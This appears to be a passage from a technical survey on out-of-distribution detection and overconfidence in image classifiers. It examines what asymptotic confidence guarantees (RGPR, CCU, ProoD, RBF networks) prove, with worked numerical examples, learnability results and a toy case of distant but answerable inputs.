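The largest gains on near-OOD images came from pretraining, for which there is no theorem about distant inputs. The methods that have such theorems changed near-OOD results by a few points at most. Each theorem concerns the limit as distance goes to infinity, which does not determine what happens at any particular distance.

### What each theorem proves

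The table compares the theorems for the main fixes with two reference theorems by Hein and colleagues, one for ordinary ReLU networks and one for radial basis function (RBF) networks.

| Classifier | Inputs covered | Limit of the confidence | Conditions | Rate or distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | Almost every input, scaled up by α | 1 | No region gives two classes identical rows of V | None |
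| Bayesian last layer | Every input, scaled up by α | A constant, at most σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8)·λ_min)) | Two classes, Gaussian weights, probit formula | None |
| RGPR | Every non-zero input, scaled up by α | 1/K | Gaussian weights, network linearised in its weights, probit formula | For two classes, the logit shrinks like 1/√α |
| CCU | Every input, as its distance to the nearest training image grows | 1/K | Every bump for unfamiliar images is wider than every bump for familiar ones | An explicit distance |
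| ProoD | Non-zero inputs, scaled up by α, for which some unit in the discriminator's last hidden layer keeps growing | 1/K | Negative weights in the discriminator's last layer | None stated |
| RBF network | Every input, as its distance to the nearest training image grows | 1/K | None beyond the form of the network | An explicit distance |

Four of the theorems concern a single input scaled by a growing factor. For each input, the confidence stays near its limit beyond some factor, but there is no upper bound on that factor across inputs. For example, a discriminator like ProoD's could have two inputs and g(x) = 3 − |x₁|. Along the x₁ axis, g falls to −5 at a distance of 8 from the origin. In a direction where x₁ makes up 1% of the length, g reaches −5 only at a distance of 800. Along the x₂ axis, g stays at 3 forever, which is the exception in ProoD's theorem. Every other direction has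 the right limit, but no single distance is enough for all of them. The theorems for CCU and RBF networks use the distance to the nearest training image instead, so one distance covers all directions.

ProoD and RGPR also approach their limits at different rates as the input is scaled up by α. In ProoD's proof, g falls in proportion to α, so the amount by which confidence exceeds 1/K shrinks exponentially. If g falls by 1 for each unit of α, increasing α by about 4.6 cuts the excess by a factor of 100. RGPR's two-class logit shrinks like 1/√α, so cutting it by a factor of 100, from 4 to 0.04, requires an input 10,000 times as large.

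The theorems for the Bayesian last layer and RGPR apply to formulas that approximate the averaged prediction. Averaging ten sampled networks instead, as in the RGPR experiments, can leave confidence well above 1/K however far the input is from the training data.

A classifier can also behave well far from the training data without a theorem that guarantees it. GOOD did so in the random directions that Meinke and colleagues tested. This was because all the units in its last hidden layer were switched off in every outer region they examined, which leaves the logits constant. GOOD's training does not ensure this in other directions.

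### A cut-off that no image can reach

The limit at infinity implies little about images, because the distance between them is bounded. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, so the Euclidean distance between two images is at most √3072, or about 55.4, which is the distance between an all-black and an all-white picture.

Take any classifier with logits f(x), and let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest training image. Multiply all the logits by

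- 1 if d(x) is at most 56,
- 57 − d(x) if d(x) is between 56 and 57,
- 0 if d(x) is above 57.

Beyond a distance of 57 every logit is zero, so every class has probability exactly 1/K. All the training images lie within 55.4 of the origin, so this holds for every input more than 112.5 from the origin. The new classifier has a stronger guarantee than any of the fixes in the table because it reaches 1/K exactly, it has no exceptional directions, and the distance is known in advance.

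The new classifier also gives every valid image the same probabilities as the original, because no valid image is farther than 55.4 from a training image. If the original gave a leopard a 99% probability of being a cat, the new one does too. Accuracy, AUROC, FPR@95 and calibration error are therefore unchanged on every possible set of valid images.

Conversely, a classifier could be perfectly calibrated on every valid image and still reach full confidence outside the cube of valid pixel values. The ACET classifier for CIFAR-100 came close to this on scaled-up noise, where its confidence was low only when the pixels were clipped to the valid range.

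Every published fix does more than this cut-off. Meinke and Hein certified low confidence in whole regions around images of uniform noise, so the low-confidence area of their CCU classifiers begins well inside the cube. The evidence for this is the certificate and the measurements on noise, not the limit at infinity, which would hold even if CCU had no effect on any image.

### The RBF radius and its length scale

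The cut-off also shows that an explicit distance is useful only if it is short enough to matter for the inputs the classifier will receive. Its own distance of 57 is too long to be useful.

The RBF theorem illustrates this. In its formula for the squared distance, (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)), γ sets the length scale, with a small γ giving wide bumps, and A bounds the difference between two classes' weights. The table below gives the distances for K = 10, ε = 0.01 and A = 1,000. The last column divides each distance by √3072 to give the root-mean-square difference per pixel value.

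| γ | Distance at which the guarantee starts | Difference per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 30.4 | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | 96.2 | 1.74 (impossible for valid images) |

The weights hardly matter by comparison. Reducing A from 1,000 to 10 shortens the first distance only from 3.0 to 2.2.

With γ = 0.001 the guarantee, like the cut-off, covers no image. With γ = 0.01 it covers only images whose pixels differ from those of every training image by more than half the pixel range on average. This usually excludes even uniform noise, whose typical distance from a CIFAR image is between 16 (if the image is plain grey) and 32 (if every pixel value is 0 or 1). With γ = 0.1 the guarantee easily covers uniform noise.

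With γ = 1, the guarantee covers any input that differs from every training image by more than about 14 of the 255 brightness levels. Few new photographs of a dog would match a training photograph that closely, so the classifier would be provably unsure about most of the images it is supposed to recognise. If the length scale is too long, the guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar images. A value in between can separate photographs from noise but not cats from leopards, because a new photograph of a leopard is about as far from the training images, pixel by pixel, as a new photograph of a cat.

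CCU's explicit distance also has to be compared with how far familiar images lie from the centre. In the one-dimensional example with two bumps, confidence fell to 0.11 at 3.7 widths of the narrow bump. With 3,072 dimensions, it falls to 0.11 at about 75 widths, but a typical familiar image is then about 55 widths from the centre. The guarantee therefore starts at 1.4 times the distance of an ordinary familiar image, so it covers noise but not an image of a leopard.

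### What limits detection near the data

If the exact densities p_in of familiar inputs and p_out of unfamiliar ones were known, the best possible detector would reject inputs with a low ratio p_in(x) / p_out(x). No other detector that wrongly rejects the same share of familiar inputs would catch more of the unfamiliar ones. ProoD's discriminator estimates this ratio. Meinke and colleagues note that for a perfect discriminator, exp(g(x)) equals the ratio multiplied by the relative frequency of the two kinds of input, a constant that does not change how inputs are ranked.

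Even this detector makes mistakes where the two densities overlap. As with overlapping features, the share of familiar inputs that a detector rejects plus the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts is at least the overlap. Retraining can reduce overlap in the features, but no network can remove the error caused by overlap in the inputs themselves.

A one-dimensional example gives the size of the effect. Let familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs one with mean m and the same standard deviation. The best possible results are:

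| m | AUROC | FPR@95 | Smallest sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 74.1% | 61.7% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| 6 | above 99.9% | below 0.01% | 0.3% |

Adding a guarantee at infinity changes none of these figures, since almost all the inputs lie within ten units of zero.

For photographs, the unavoidable overlap is often small. If CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 overlapped much, detectors with pretrained features could not separate them as well as they do. Weaker detectors fail on the same images because nobody knows p_out when the classifier is trained.

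Distance from the familiar data, a natural substitute for the ratio when p_out is unavailable, can disagree with it completely. Suppose that unfamiliar inputs form a narrow Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. At x = 0, the centre of the training data, an unfamiliar input is ten times as likely as a familiar one. The best detector therefore rejects the most typical inputs and accepts the outlying ones. Real classes are rarely arranged so neatly, but NINCO's Galápagos fur seals come close.

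### Learning a detector from familiar data alone

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and colleagues (2024) used probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory to study what can be learned when p_out, the distribution of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, is missing. A family of problems is learnable in this theory if one algorithm, given enough examples, very probably comes close to the best possible result on every problem in the family. Fang and colleagues found a condition that any learnable family of OOD detection problems must satisfy, and used it to prove that detection is not learnable in several scenarios. They also found that some of the conditions behind these impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gave theoretical support for some existing detectors.

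The Gaussian example illustrates how such an impossibility can arise. The unfamiliar inputs have mean 2 in one world and −2 in another, while the familiar data are the same in both. An algorithm trained only on the familiar data must therefore produce the same detector in both worlds. If the world were known, rejecting inputs above 1 in the first or below −1 in the second would hold the sum of the two error rates to 32%. Otherwise, the best compromise is to reject anything more than about 1.34 from zero, which gives a sum of 43% however much familiar data is available.

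If the unfamiliar inputs are moved out to 6 and −6, rejecting everything more than 3 from zero gives a sum of 0.4% in either world, against a best possible 0.3%. Far from the data, it hardly matters which direction the unfamiliar inputs will come from, because a detector can reject in all directions while losing very few familiar inputs. Near the data, rejecting in all directions also rejects many familiar inputs. This is why a method that lowers confidence everywhere far away can succeed without any training outliers, and why near-OOD results depended so heavily on the training outliers or on what a network had learned in pretraining.

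Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one number of examples must suffice for every problem in the family, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the problem. In several cases, problems that are not uniformly learnable are non-uniformly learnable. For every learnable case, they give an algorithm and the number of examples it needs.

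One simple detector accepts an input only if it lies within a distance r of some training example, and the engineer shrinks r as the training set grows. If unfamiliar inputs never come closer than 0.1 to familiar ones, the detector works once r is below 0.1 and the training examples are dense enough to cover the familiar inputs. If the gap is 0.001, it still works eventually, but needs far more examples. Enough examples will handle any particular gap above zero, but no fixed number of examples will handle all of them. For data with ten independent directions of variation, halving r takes about 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000, times as many examples. Even under the more optimistic theory, then, near-OOD detection can require vastly more examples than far-OOD detection, and the detector fails if the gap is zero.

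### Label blindness

A network can also lose the information that a detector needs, even when the images contain it. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?*, the source of the adjacent benchmark of faces, cars and food, proves this for networks trained without labels.

The theorem assumes that an image consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and that the training task y₁ depends only on x₁. For photographs of faces, x₁ could be the person and x₂ the expression, if every person is equally likely to have each expression. Contrastive training may need only the person. The network turns the image into a representation z, and the theorem assumes that training minimises

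I(x; z) − β · I(z; y₁),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and β sets the balance between the terms. The first term penalises everything that z retains about the image, and the second rewards what is useful for the task.

Suppose there are 1,024 equally common people and seven equally common expressions. Identifying the person takes 10 bits. Storing the expression as well would raise the first term by 2.8 bits without improving the second, so the best representation drops it. In general, the theorem states that if z retains all that the task requires and minimises the loss, then I(x₂; z) = 0.

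A second result shows that selecting on x₂ provides no information about x₁, so leaving angry faces out of the training set doesn't lead the network to represent anger. The representation then has the same distribution for angry and happy faces, and any detector built on it has an AUROC of 50%.

Strict independence is rare, so the paper also uses Fano's inequality, a standard bound on the error P of guessing one of n labels y from data x:

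H_b(P) + P · log(n − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(x; y),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label and H_b(P) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong. With seven equally common expressions and a representation that has no information about them, the guess is wrong at least 86% of the time, as with random guessing. If the representation has half a bit of information, the error is still at least 51%. These are bounds on naming the expression, and they don't translate directly into an AUROC.

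The proof depends on training that discards everything the task doesn't need. Real networks don't discard all of it, which may be why some detectors trained without labels did slightly better than chance on faces. The paper draws its conclusion only for training without labels, but the theorem applies to any task that depends on x₁ alone, which can include sorting images into known classes. The same argument could therefore explain the feature collapse that SNGP tries to prevent.

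The paper adds that no one can guarantee that a deployed system will never receive unfamiliar inputs that overlap with familiar ones. The usual benchmarks don't expose this problem because their unfamiliar images come from a different dataset, so a detector can succeed by using features unrelated to the labels. A guarantee at infinity doesn't protect against overlapping inputs. A face classifier with ProoD's discriminator attached could return 1/K for every scaled-up input and still treat an angry face exactly like a happy one.

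### Far from the data but answerable

All the fixes for overconfidence at infinity assume that an input far from the training data has no reliable answer. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Exactness at Inference*. Their target function is sin(x² + y²), which depends only on the distance r from the origin. They trained on 1,200 points with r between 1 and 2.2 and tested at r between 2.2 and 4.

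The sine repeats every 2π, so some distant points have the same value as points in the training range. At r = 3, for example, r² is 9, and 9 − 2π is about 2.72, which is the square of 1.65. Anyone who knows that the function is periodic in r² can therefore get the value at r = 3 from the training data at r = 1.65. At r = 2.5, r² is 6.25, and no training point is a whole number of periods away, so the data leave the value there undetermined even though r = 2.5 is closer to the training range.

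Matches of this kind existed for 56.3% of the test points. The matched points were on average farther from the nearest training point than the unmatched points (1.16 against 0.82), so distance did worse than chance at identifying the unanswerable points. Disagreement among an ensemble of six networks also did worse than chance. Rocha and colleagues recovered the exact function by searching over formulas built from a fixed set of operations. Its error on the matched points was about 10⁻¹⁶, compared with 4.4 for the ensemble.

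Rocha and colleagues call it a false abstention when a distance-based detector rejects the matched points. That label suits a system that has the formula, but not the ensemble. The ensemble's error was about as large on the matched points as on the others (4.4 and 4.2), so abstaining on both was right. Whether a model can answer a distant input depends on how well it has captured the rule behind the data, and a network that has only fitted the training region hasn't captured it. The search could also miss the rule. When they removed the sine from its operations, it returned a wrong formula without a warning, although the poor fit to the training data would have exposed the error.

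This is a toy problem with two inputs and a numerical target, so it gives little evidence of how often the same thing happens with photographs. The nearest equivalent is a corrupted image. A photograph of a dog with heavy static can be far from every training image in pixel distance and still obviously show a dog, so a classifier that had learned to recognize dogs by their defining features would be right to answer.

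### When the limit matters

The strongest case for asymptotic guarantees is that many inputs are not confined to a fixed range. A bank balance, a concentration in a blood sample, a pressure sensor reading and the time since a diagnosis can all lie far outside the range in the training data. The problem probably isn't limited to ReLUs. Rocha and colleagues tested a network with GELUs, smooth activation functions common in transformers, and its predictions also diverged from the target on both sides of the training data.

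Faulty preprocessing can also produce scaled-up images. Image files usually store pixel values from 0 to 255, and many networks expect values from 0 to 1. If a program skips the division by 255, every input reaches the network 255 times larger than it should be. This moves the input along a ray, much farther than was typically needed to make ordinary classifiers overconfident about noise.

Even here, how fast confidence falls matters. In the invented two-class example of RGPR, confidence is still 97% at α = 255, the same as at α = 1. Confidence fell sooner with constants tuned for real networks. Kristiadi and colleagues scaled up 1,000 test images from each of four datasets and found that RGPR's confidence reached its limit at a small scaling factor, and that RGPR had no pronounced effect on the unscaled images. With the last-layer Laplace approximation alone, confidence on MNIST digits stayed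 far above 10%.

For images, a much simpler remedy is to check that every pixel value lies in the permitted range. This catches every input scaled beyond that range and doesn't require a new classifier. For a table with hundreds of columns, the same check requires someone to choose a limit for each column and keep the limits up to date. A theorem that covers every direction is more useful there, as long as its guarantee starts at a distance from the training data that is short compared with the data's spread.

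Hein and colleagues also argue that low confidence where a classifier has never seen data is a minimal requirement for any classifier. The requirement is easy to meet. RGPR can be added to an existing Bayesian network without retraining it. Meinke and colleagues report that ProoD's negative weights did not measurably reduce accuracy or detection. They also combined a ready-made outlier exposure classifier with a separately trained discriminator. On the task with nine groups of animals, accuracy stayed at 97.1% and AUROC on flowers at 96.9%, while the guaranteed AUROC against small pixel changes rose from 0% to 50.1%. The discriminator used less than a third as much memory as the classifier. Training it on CIFAR took about 16 hours on one graphics processor, although they found that a tenth of the training would have been enough.

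A minimal requirement is useful mainly for exposing classifiers that fail it, since passing it proves little, as the cut-off shows. The requirement should also match the inputs that can occur. Mahalanobis distance rejects nearly every input that is scaled up far enough, yet with one of NINCO's classifiers it accepted every plain black picture. The black picture is the better minimal test for a camera, because someone may leave the lens covered. Scaled-up inputs are a realistic test for a pressure sensor that can fail at any voltage, because the classifier will receive such inputs in use.
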